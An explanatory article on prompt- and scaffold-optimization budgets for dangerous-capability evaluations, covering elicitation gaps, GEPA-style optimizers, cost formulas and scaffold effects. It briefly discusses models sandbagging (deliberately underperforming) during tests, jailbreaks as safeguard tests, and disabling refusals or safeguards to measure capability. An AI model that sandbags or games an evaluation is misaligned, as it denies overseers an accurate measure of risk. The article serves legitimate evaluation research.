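# How much prompt optimization budget dangerous-capability evaluations should spend

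## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and what does it mean to optimize its prompts?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform, or substantially help with, tasks that could cause serious harm. AI developers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run these tests before a model is released. Most concern attacks on computer networks, biological and chemical weapons, or the automation of AI research. The results influence release decisions because the large developers have published frameworks in which they commit to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given level of capability.

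The models being evaluated are large language models, which take in text and produce text. The text an evaluator gives the model is the prompt, and its wording affects the result. For example, a model may fail at a task and then solve it once the prompt includes advice to break the problem into parts. Optimizing an evaluation's prompts means searching for the wording, and often the surrounding software, that makes the model perform best. The search takes time and money, and no one can try every prompt. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the evaluator stopped searching too soon.

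### One evaluation from start to finish

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides a capability evaluation into four steps. The evaluator first specifies a risk metric, which is a measure of the harm in question, and then chooses a proxy task that resembles the harmful task or contains easier parts of it. Next, the evaluator elicits the model's best performance on the proxy, and finally extrapolates from that to the risk metric. In practice, these steps are followed by a comparison with a capability threshold and then a decision.

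OpenAI went through the whole sequence with its model Astra in the summer of 2026. The threat was that someone could use the model to break into well-defended systems. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a threshold for this threat, called Critical. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

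Nobody can test this by attacking real critical systems, so OpenAI used proxies. One was a set of 22 puzzles in which the model had to break into a piece of software to obtain a secret string of text, called the flag. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra recovered the flag in 10 of the puzzles, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, recovered it in one. OpenAI's experts also had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel in a lab. For elicitation, they gave it a high reasoning setting, web access and up to 64 subagents, but no hints. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a build of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

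OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By September 1, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It had delayed parts of development and release to strengthen its safeguards, and it planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first.

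Astra was an easy case in one respect, because its successes showed that it had reached the capability threshold. Prompt budgets matter most when scores are low and a developer wants to conclude that the model is below the threshold.

### The parts of a test: an agent that solves security puzzles

Capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), which are puzzles with hidden flags, are a convenient running example. Many are now too easy for the strongest models, and OpenAI has retired its older internal CTF set as saturated, but the same terms apply to harder tests. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup simple enough to follow in full. The study used an openly available model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, and puzzle sets that included 100 puzzles from a competition for high-school students.

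Their model works as an agent that issues a command, receives the output and chooses its next command. The prompt contains the general instructions and the description of the puzzle. The scaffold is all the software around the model, including the tools it can call, the memory of earlier commands and outputs, the workflow that determines when it plans and when it acts, and the prompts. A rollout is one scored attempt at one puzzle. By default, Wei and colleagues allowed 20 rounds of interaction per attempt.

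A verifier is anything the searcher can use to check whether an attempt succeeded. In a CTF, this only requires comparing the submitted flag with the correct one. Other fields have no check this easy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 relied partly on expert panels to score plans for biological and chemical attacks against a rubric. Of three chemistry experts, two rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and the third gave it zero.

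Because the same agent may solve a puzzle on one attempt and fail on the next, evaluators often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Wei and colleagues estimate it by running each puzzle k₀ times, counting the c successes, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(k₀ − c, k) / C(k₀, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the k₀ are all failures. Suppose an agent solves a puzzle in 3 of 12 rollouts. Its pass@1 is 0.25, while its pass@4 is 1 − 126/495, or about 0.75. The score for the whole test is the average over all puzzles. A reader who does not know k can therefore make little of a success rate.

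To optimize a prompt, a person or a program called a prompt optimizer tries it on some puzzles, looks at the scores and failed attempts, revises the prompt and tries again, keeping whatever works best. The winning prompt may score well because of quirks in those puzzles, so its final score should come from held-out tasks, which are not used to choose or revise the prompt. Wei and colleagues discarded 10 unsolvable puzzles and divided the other 90 into 54 for development and 36 for the final test.

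Work of this kind is called elicitation. The term also covers the techniques in the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, such as giving the model a command line, choosing the best of several answers, or having several copies of the model criticize one another. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further, is another method. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluation measured and the score that more or better elicitation would reach. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, eight hours on a single H100, a data-center chip, raised performance on the high-school puzzles by more than 40% relative to the baseline, so the elicitation gap at the baseline was at least that large.

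### Why a low score proves so little

A single success establishes that an agent can recover the flag, even if later attempts fail, but a failure establishes only that the agent did not succeed with this prompt, this scaffold and this number of attempts. Let S be the best score among the setups the evaluator tried, and let M be the best score among all the setups that someone could try. Because M covers every setup the evaluator tried, S can never exceed M, aside from chance variation. The elicitation gap is M − S, and the evaluator observes only S.

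A measured score is therefore a lower bound on capability, but a decision that a model is safe to release needs an upper bound, some assurance that M lies below the threshold. The two are often confused, partly because the literature defines evaluations by their goal. Redwood Research, for example, describes a capability evaluation as producing a number that upper-bounds what a model will achieve, which is what the release decision requires. Testing itself provides only a lower bound, as *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of offensive AI, stresses about providers' evaluations. To get from a lower bound to an upper bound, an evaluator needs a further argument, usually that the search was at least as thorough as anyone else's will be, plus a required safety margin between the measured score and the threshold to cover what the search missed. *The Singapore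 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability.

Individual results show the same difficulty. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model must predict which of five candidate proteins will bind to a target. OpenAI had used 30% as an indicative threshold. Astra scored 0%, as did a version of it trained not to refuse, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Astra may be worse at this task, or a different prompt might have raised its score; we can't tell which from the zeros alone. (OpenAI has since retired the test, after finding that some interim versions of the model could infer part of the setup from a variable name.) A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is a more direct warning sign. AISI gave a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 100 million tokens (short chunks of text) per attempt on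 a simulated corporate network, and the model got through in 6 of 10 attempts. Performance was still rising at that limit, according to the news article *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

A score therefore means little without an account of the effort behind it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a test configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends that providers publish their results explicitly as lower bounds, together with the elicitation conditions.

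The lower bound applies only to the proxy task, and only when the successes are genuine. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in the model's training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. How proxy results relate to real harm is also uncertain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear whether chemical and biological tests underestimate or overestimate risk. A larger prompt budget can narrow the elicitation gap on the proxy task, but it cannot make a poor proxy a better measure of real harm.

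### Two things an upper bound might cover

Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of elicitation that use much the same techniques for different purposes. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what a human adversary could get a model to do by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what the model might do in deployment, where some input could trigger dangerous behavior that never appeared in the test. For example, the model might have been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) during it.

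A red team, a group that plays the attacker, stands in for the human adversary, and the bound holds if the team is at least as capable as that adversary. In Redwood's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors has more people than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably more skill per person. This argument works only while conditions stay fixed, because no team can stand in for the entire machine-learning research community over the coming years. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers therefore has to repeat the evaluation as prompting and scaffolding methods improve. A developer that has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot take them back if a later test gives a worse result.

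The effect of the model's own conduct is harder to bound, and more prompt optimization may not help. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a formal argument that, on tasks that involve only telling things apart, a model with an ability can behave exactly like one without it. If so, behavioral tests alone can't put an upper bound on a model's ability unless the model cooperates.

How much to optimize prompts is mainly a question for the first problem. There, evaluators can set their budget by the effort an adversary could make, and AISI's elicitation protocol likewise distinguishes actors by technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. The problems are not fully independent, though, because a red team working with a sandbagging model would underestimate what an adversary could extract by some other route. A human-bounding result therefore depends on the assumption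 that the model is not sandbagging.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

Public models refuse many dangerous requests, and developers add classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block misuse. Evaluators test these defenses to find out whether an attacker can get past them, and run capability tests to find out what the model could do if one succeeded. To measure capability separately from the defenses, they often test a "helpful-only" model, a version trained not to refuse, or switch off the external safeguards.

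Anthropic ran its cybersecurity capability tests on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off and tested the robustness of the safeguards separately. For several biology tests, it used an earlier helpful-only snapshot because refusals had lowered the scores, though even that snapshot occasionally refused. The AI Security Institute also disabled cyber safeguards for the tests on its hardest simulated network. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it reports that both models broke in on every completed run. This result does not show what a member of the public could do with the released product.

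Optimizing prompts in a capability test means searching for a prompt that makes the model succeed at a task, when it is already supposed to comply. In a safeguard test, the search is for a jailbreak, a prompt that makes the model comply. This distinction matters less for models with public weights, because an attacker can train the refusals away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, therefore fine-tuned the open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They found that it still fell short of OpenAI's o3, a closed model below the company's High threshold in both areas.

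### What a budget consists of

The optimization budget is everything used to search for a good prompt or scaffold. Evaluators count it in rollouts, tokens, dollars or hours of staff time, and the conversion between these units varies enormously from task to task. A rollout on a high-school puzzle takes at most a few dozen commands. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest successful run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. Where experts have to judge the output, their time may run out long before the money does.

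The timing of the spending also matters. Wei and colleagues distinguish adaptation-time compute, which an attacker spends improving the agent before using it on a target, from deployment-time compute, which the agent uses while it works on the target. Rewriting the agent's workflow on practice puzzles uses adaptation-time compute, while allowing more attempts or more rounds per attempt uses deployment-time compute. Prompt search can use either kind. An optimizer that looks for one good prompt on the 54 development puzzles spends adaptation-time compute, and the attacker can reuse that prompt on any number of later targets. The prompt refinement that Wei and colleagues tested spends deployment-time compute, because the model rewrites its prompt after each failed attempt at the current puzzle.

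The target often determines which kind is available. An attacker with a copy of a program can attack it thousands of times from the same starting point. If a login page locks the account after a few wrong guesses, the attacker has to optimize beforehand on a replica.

The costs multiply quickly in either case. An optimizer that tries 50 prompts once each on 54 tasks uses 2,700 rollouts. If each rollout cost $50, as the fastest Zero Energy run did, the search would cost $135,000, excluding any scoring on held-out tasks.

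## How does an automated prompt optimizer spend its budget?

A search that tests 50 prompts once each on 54 tasks uses as many runs on the worst prompt as on the best. Automated optimizers are designed to waste fewer runs by learning from earlier attempts and dropping bad prompts early. GEPA, released in 2025, does both, and much of the recent research either builds on it or checks its results.

### Earlier optimizers

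The Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), from 2022, set the pattern for later optimizers. It shows a language model some solved examples, asks for instructions that would produce those answers, scores each proposed instruction on a set of tasks and keeps the best. APE can also run further rounds of search. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, an audit of prompt optimizers, Chen (2026) points out that this option is off by default because the gains stop within a few rounds.

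Later programs used earlier results to guide new proposals. *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) traces the line from APE to OPRO, which shows the model its earlier instructions and their scores before asking for a new one, and to EvoPrompt, which evolves a population of prompts. Promptbreeder also evolves prompts, using a language model to make random changes and keeping the versions that score better.

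MIPROv2 searches over a prompt's instructions and solved examples together. On its "heavy" setting, it prepares 18 candidate instructions and 18 sets of examples. It then uses Bayesian optimization, a statistical method that predicts from the scores so far which combination is worth testing next.

These programs learn mainly from scores. A failed attempt at a security puzzle scores zero, but it also produces pages of commands and error messages that could explain the failure, and GEPA uses that text.

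### One iteration of GEPA

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a program whose name is short for "Genetic-Pareto". The user supplies a starting prompt and two sets of practice tasks: a feedback set to learn from and a validation set for comparing prompts. GEPA scores the starting prompt on the whole validation set and places it in a pool of candidates. It then repeats five steps:

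1. Choose a parent prompt from the pool.
2. Run the parent on a small batch of feedback tasks (three in the original experiments) and record the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any explanation of the score.
3. Give this record to a language model, which works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same small batch, and discard it if the score has not improved.
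5. If it has improved, run the revised prompt on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score. When a system uses several prompts, one for each stage of the work, GEPA revises one per iteration, in rotation.

Step 3, the reflection, can turn a one-line prompt into a page of advice. One of the test systems answers questions by searching for documents twice. Its original prompt for the second search contained only the names of the inputs and the output. The evolved prompt contains an explanation that the first search often covers just one part of the question, and an instruction to look for whatever is missing. For instance, if the first document gives the population of a parish and the question concerns the wider region, the second query should name the region.

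The same method works on the security puzzles described earlier. In *Prompt Engineering for Security Agents*, Chester (2026) imagines an agent that quickly spots a database flaw but then wastes ten turns on the wrong syntax because it has mistaken a MySQL database for Postgres. The score would show only a slow success, but a model that reads the transcript can add an instruction to identify the database first.

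### Why the best prompt is not always the parent

Always choosing the prompt with the highest average in step 1 can lose useful advice. In an example adapted from Chester's, prompt A scores 0.42 on a puzzle about database injection, 0.20 on one about unsafe data loading and 0.19 on one about file access, while prompt B scores 0, 0.75 and 0.56. B has the better average, but a search that revised only B would lose whatever advice in A helped with the database puzzle.

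GEPA keeps both prompts. It selects the prompts with the top score on at least one validation task, then removes any that another prompt equals or beats on every task. The remaining prompts form a Pareto frontier. GEPA then draws a parent from them at random, with probability proportional to the number of tasks each prompt leads, so B would have a two-thirds chance and A one third.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this choice by changing only GEPA's selection rule. With the small open model Qwen3 8B on four tasks, the starting prompts averaged 48.8. GEPA's original rule raised the average to 61.3, compared with 54.9 when the search always revised the best prompt and 54.0 when it worked from the best four. In one run that always revised the best prompt, the search found a better prompt early, then used the rest of its budget on failed attempts to improve it.

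GEPA can also merge two prompts from separate lines of descent. Merging raised GPT-4.1 mini's six-task average by about one point but lowered Qwen3 8B's by more than two. In *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried nine configurations and found that merging could help both models with the right settings. Finding those settings also takes rollouts, which published budgets rarely count.

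### Budgets and results

The main comparison covered six tasks: answering questions from several documents (HotpotQA), obeying precise formatting rules (IFBench), finding evidence for claims (HoVer), rewriting requests to protect private data (PUPA) and two sets of mathematics problems. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, adjusts the model's weights and leaves the prompt alone. These are the held-out scores that Agrawal and colleagues report for Qwen3 8B:

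| Task | GEPA's rollouts | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GRPO (24,000 rollouts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 6,871 | 42.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 43.3 |
| IFBench | 3,593 | 36.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 35.9 |
| HoVer | 7,051 | 35.3 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 38.7 |
| PUPA | 2,426 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 86.7 |
| AIME-2025 | 1,839 | 27.3 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 38.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 1,839 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 51.3 |

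GEPA gained 9.6 points on average here, and 12.2 with GPT-4.1 mini. It beat reinforcement learning on every task except AIME-2025.

Agrawal and colleagues gave GEPA roughly as many rollouts on each task as MIPROv2 had used, to make the comparison fair. The number MIPROv2 uses depends on its settings, the size of the validation set and the number of prompts in the system. The researchers did not choose budgets such as 7,051 rollouts because the score had stopped rising, so the budgets don't show how many rollouts a search needs.

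GEPA's score climbs steeply at first. It matched the best validation score of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, after between 243 and 1,179 rollouts, depending on the task. On IFBench, GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts, and the remaining four-fifths of its budget brought no improvement. On other tasks it found its best prompt much later, in the slowest case after about a quarter of the 24,000 rollouts that GRPO used.

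*AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports scores for smaller budgets. With ordinary GEPA on the paper's version of HoVer, the best validation score averaged 36.1 after 624 rollouts and 42.5 after 1,120. On most other tasks, the later part of the run added between about half a point and two and a half points. At around 1,000 rollouts, a search may therefore be close to its plateau on one task and far from it on another, and the evaluator can only tell by plotting the score against the number of rollouts.

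Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation, where the scores serve only to choose among prompts, not to write better ones. On the feedback tasks, it needed between 79 and 737 rollouts to reach its best performance. *P^2O* (2026), which combines GEPA with reinforcement learning, similarly reports that with a budget of 10,000 rollouts, fewer than 300 distinct examples typically reached the reflection step.

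### The cost of a run

The five steps give a simple formula. Let b be the size of the small batch, v the number of validation tasks and p the share of revised prompts that pass the test in step 4. The run begins with v rollouts to score the starting prompt. Each iteration then uses b rollouts for the parent and b for the revised prompt, and, with probability p, another v for full validation. The average cost of an iteration is therefore

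2b + pv,

and a budget of B rollouts pays for about (B − v) / (2b + pv) iterations.

With b = 3, v = 100, p = 0.3 and a budget of 3,000 rollouts, each iteration uses 6 + 30 = 36 rollouts on average. Validating the initial prompt uses 100, and the remaining 2,900 allow about 80 iterations and 24 accepted prompts. Full validation uses 2,500 rollouts, or 84% of the total used, while only 240 produce transcripts for the reflection step.

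A small published run agrees closely with the formula. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on competition mathematics with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, a batch of 5 and 100 validation tasks. GEPA proposed five prompts and accepted three, which by the formula should take 100 + 50 + 300 = 450 rollouts. The logged total was 445. This exceeded the nominal budget of 400 because GEPA checks the limit only between iterations and finishes any validation it has begun. The run raised the held-out score from 85.2% to 90.8% with only five proposals.

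*Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with a term added for the reflection calls. Its runs typically needed three to five attempts per accepted prompt, an acceptance rate p of 0.2 to 0.33, but the worst run needed 46. Reflection made up less than 5% of the calls in every run, yet it accounted for a median of 27% of the spending when a cheap model did the tasks and a strong one did the reflection.

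At one cent per rollout, the 3,000-rollout example costs $30 plus the reflection calls. Rollouts on short questions can cost less. In Chen's audit, a GEPA run with GPT-4.1 mini cost $11.34 on average, including the final test, for 3,936 rollouts, or about 0.3 cents each. At ten dollars per rollout, a plausible price for an agent that works for hours, the 3,000-rollout search costs $30,000.

Time can be as tight a limit as money, because each iteration depends on the results of earlier ones. Even with all the rollouts within a step running in parallel, 80 iterations would take about 41 days if each rollout took as long as the fastest successful attack on Zero Energy.

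### Spending less on validation

By this formula, reducing the validation set from 100 tasks to 25 allows about 220 iterations and 66 accepted prompts from the same 3,000 rollouts. But it also makes the validation scores noisier. For a prompt that succeeds about half the time, the standard error doubles from 5 to 10 points, and the search is more likely to return a prompt that scored well by chance.

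In Chester's own run, GEPA had 250 rollouts and ten web puzzles, three of them for validation. The agent, running on GPT-5.5-Cyber, already solved all three with the starting prompt, so only its speed could improve. The chosen prompt scored slightly lower on one puzzle and four to five points higher on the other two. It had also grown from a few lines to several pages, with advice that fitted particular practice puzzles. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes the same pattern on command-line tasks, where GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 195 and filled with lessons about individual tasks.

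Better screening would save more rollouts. A test on three tasks is a weak filter. Chen and colleagues examined 458 revised prompts that had passed it, and only 233 beat their original versions on full validation. At that rate, about half of the 24 accepted prompts in the example would be no better than the prompts they came from, and validating each of them would have used 100 rollouts.

Chen and colleagues propose AdaGEPA, a successor to GEPA that replaces one of the three feedback tasks with one that targets a known weakness of the parent prompt. It reached higher average validation scores than GEPA on six benchmarks. In a ten-run repetition on one of them, however, AdaGEPA led by 1.6 points at half the budget but had no lead by the end. This suggests that better feedback sometimes helps the search reach the same score sooner.

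Zhou and Cheng's program first builds a pool of 100 prompts using only the small-batch test, then fully validates 20 of them. In the example above, each accepted prompt takes 2b/p = 20 rollouts before validation, so 3,000 rollouts would be enough to generate 100 candidates and fully validate ten. In tests of Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on five benchmarks, the better of their two selection rules beat GEPA in nine of ten comparisons, even though GEPA had 30 full validations.

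### Independent tests, and prompts that got worse

An optimizer can return a prompt that does worse on held-out tasks than the starting prompt. In the table above, MIPROv2 lowered the score on three of the six tasks, including a drop of more than seven points on AIME-2025. GEPA with merging lowered the IFBench score from 36.9 to 28.2. Plain GEPA never scored below the starting prompt in the experiments by Agrawal and colleagues. However, Zhou and Cheng found that it beat the starting prompt in only five of their ten comparisons, and on a set of hard reasoning problems it lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score from 25.2 to 21.1.

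Part of the explanation may be that Zhou and Cheng had each small model revise its own prompts, while Giummarra and colleagues gave that job to a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. They found gains of 5.6 and 7.6 points in mathematics for two open models but no gain on HotpotQA, where both models already scored above 81 with a one-line instruction. For one of them, GEPA tried revisions but returned the original prompt. A different optimizer, SkillOpt, lowered both models' HotpotQA scores; with DeepSeek, the rule it added led to longer answers, which the scoring penalized. Prompt search has little room to improve scores that are already high, and *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports no statistically significant accuracy gains from structured prompt search on frontier reasoning models.

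An optimizer that returns a prompt worse than the starting one wastes the evaluator's money, but it need not distort the result if the evaluator also runs the starting prompt on the held-out tasks and keeps the better score.

Chen tested whether GEPA needs reflection, mutation and parent selection by replacing them with something close to APE. The simpler method shows a model some random examples, asks it for a prompt, validates the result and keeps the best one. With GPT-4.1 mini on the six tasks, it matched GEPA's average while using 1,761 rollouts against 3,936, at $7.70 a run. GEPA was six points better on HotpotQA, but the simpler method made up the difference on other tasks. These results come from a single run per task, and the budgets were very uneven: five tasks needed between 320 and 1,020 rollouts, but a small run on HoVer did poorly and Chen had to extend it to 7,068. Zhu, Smyth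 and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, likewise found no overall winner when they compared random, genetic and agent-guided search on three benchmarks.

This helps an evaluator judge whether a search was thorough. If simple sampling achieves most of the improvement, the choice of optimizer matters less than the number of prompts tried and the quality of the scoring. But no method was best in every case, so another optimizer may still find a better prompt after one plateaus.

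### Searching on a cheap model

Since nearly all the money goes to running the tasks, the largest saving comes from running them on a cheaper model. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that GEPA evolved on Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on the stronger GPT-4.1 mini. These prompts raised its average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts GEPA evolved on GPT-4.1 mini itself and 5.6 for prompts MIPROv2 optimized on it.

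Oved and colleagues, at IBM, turned this into a method. A cheap model attempts the tasks, a strong model does the reflection, and the finished prompt goes to a more expensive model. Across four tasks and eleven models, they compared the result with a search run entirely on the expensive model. The cheap search did at least as well in 36 of 48 cases and fell short by at most a few points in the rest. It cost 5.6 to 14 times less for most of the commercial models, and 25 to 54 times less for Google's Gemini models, which produce long chains of reasoning on every attempt. The method lost its advantage when a weak model did the reflection.

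Other evidence on transfer between models is mixed. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), models solved chess puzzles with prompts optimized for other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) found that prompts evolved on Qwen3 8B mostly helped three other models on the same task but were specific to that task. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), GEPA's prompts worked best on the model used for the search, and hand-written prompts beat them on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Transfer to a weaker model looks less promising. In *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (Lemos, Alves and Ferraz, 2025), an optimized prompt raised one agent's accuracy from 85% to 90% but made no difference on a cheaper model.

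An evaluator can allow for failed transfers by testing several prompts from the small model on the model under evaluation. Suppose a rollout costs $0.10 on the small model and $10 on the model under evaluation. The 3,000-rollout search then costs $300 on the small model, and running the five best prompts on 100 tasks each with the model under evaluation costs $5,000. The total is less than a fifth of the $30,000 it would cost to search directly on the model under evaluation, and an attacker can save money the same way.

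The shortcut fails when the small model can barely do the task, a limit that Oved and colleagues also note. GEPA accepts a revised prompt only if it scores better on the small batch, which can't happen if every attempt fails. In dangerous-capability tests, even the model under evaluation can often barely do the task. Suppose a revision raises the success rate on a hard task from 1% to 5%. On a batch of three pass-or-fail attempts, the revised prompt has only about a 14% chance of beating its parent, so GEPA would usually discard it. A larger batch helps but uses more of the budget per iteration. Giving credit for partial progress also helps, for example by counting the machines an agent has taken over on its way through a network.

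## How much do better prompts and scaffolds raise measured capability?

GEPA's average gains of roughly 10 to 12 points came from two small models on fairly short tasks. Other studies have tested stronger models and changed the whole scaffold as well as the prompt. Their results range from a loss of several points to a gain of 44 points. The gains were largest when the original scaffold suited the model poorly.

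### Early measurements

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues studied "post-training enhancements", which are ways of getting more out of a finished model, including scaffolds. They expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. According to a 2026 analysis of a public leaderboard of AI agents by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, some techniques were worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in pre-training compute, and a scaffold called LATS was worth about 10-fold. To convert such a figure into a gain in test score, an evaluator needs to know how scores on that test rise with compute.

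In 2024, the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI agents, tested GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, cybersecurity, question answering and other areas. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents. OpenAI's post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, had raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. METR then added tools, adjusted the prompts, had the agent generate eight possible actions at every step, and used a model trained on 8,947 human ratings to choose among them. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

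METR tentatively concluded that dramatic gains are hard to find once a developer has competently fine-tuned a model for agent work. It still expected that substantial improvement was possible, partly because OpenAI might have done less optimization for dangerous capabilities, which the tasks did not focus on. A poor scaffold could also lower the score. With the same model, the public scaffolds AutoGPT and a version of ReAct did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold.

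Pimpale and colleagues found a much larger gap in 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of them with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation, according to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026).

### What the prompt contributes by itself

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public collection of benchmarks, typically gives every model the same fixed prompt. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, changed that prompt in stages. They tested six models on held-out questions from seven benchmarks in medicine, mathematics and general reasoning.

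| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| HELM's standard prompt | 60.5% |
| The same instruction in a different format | 61.4% |
| With a request to reason step by step | 66.2% |
| With optimized examples or instructions as well | 66.3% |

The last row averages the results of MIPROv2, which ran 13 trials, and a random search over sets of solved examples, which ran 16. Both optimizers compared prompts on at most 100 validation questions per benchmark. Asking for reasoning produced 4.8 of the 5.8 points and required no search. The optimizers added a tenth of a point, although a longer search might have added more.

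Some models' scores changed much more than these averages. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the change of format alone raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 40.4% to 55.8%, while GPT-4o's fell from 45.5% to 41.7%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 67.6% when asked to reason and 73.2% with a prompt optimized by GEPA. But Llama 3.3 70B scored eight points lower on the same test with a prompt optimized by MIPROv2 than with HELM's standard prompt.

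o3 Mini, the only one of the six models that reasons before answering by default, gained the least, 2.3 points on average compared with 12.6 for the small Qwen3 4B. Its best average came from the reformatted prompt with no request to reason. Most current frontier models also reason by default, so developers have probably already built in the largest step in the table. But even o3 Mini improved from 57.6% to 68.4% on GPQA, and nine of those points came from the change of format. GPQA tests scientific knowledge and reasoning, not whether a model could help someone in a laboratory, so this is only loose evidence about evaluations for biological or chemical weapons.

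### Changing the whole scaffold

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 42% of the tasks with CORE-Agent, a scaffold built by the benchmark's team. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it solved 78%, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, which the team published in December 2025. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which hosts the results, lists a cost of $87 for Claude Code on its *Claude Code* page and $169 for CORE-Agent on its *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page. But the older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points lower with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent.

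The team did not know why the two models responded so differently. Anthropic might have tuned the newer model to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which help weaker models, might have held back a stronger one.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, repeated the comparison with newer models on 39 corrected tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of them in OpenAI's Codex CLI but 51.3% in CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6, however, solved all of them in CORE-Agent and 92.3% in Claude Code. An evaluator who had checked CORE-Agent with Opus 4.6 would have had good reason to trust it, and would then have underestimated GPT-5.4 by almost 44 points.

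On the corrected version, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in CORE-Agent and 89.7% in Claude Code, a gap of 7.6 points, with somewhat different reasoning settings. Faults in the original tasks and grading may therefore account for part of the earlier 36-point gap.

Starace ran a more controlled experiment on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and running code. Starace compared three scaffolds on five models and registered predictions in advance. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. The third had the model write a complete plan before using any tools.

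On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The spread between the best and worst scaffold was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 6 for GPT-5.5. The Opus figures exclude attempts affected by a software fault, and counting those as failures shrinks its spread from 28 points to 14. Starace turned off extended reasoning in every model. ReAct had a web browser where the other scaffolds had a search tool, so the difference in tools could explain part of the result. Lack of effort probably doesn't, since ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt at this level across the five models, compared with 6.4 for the scaffold that planned first.

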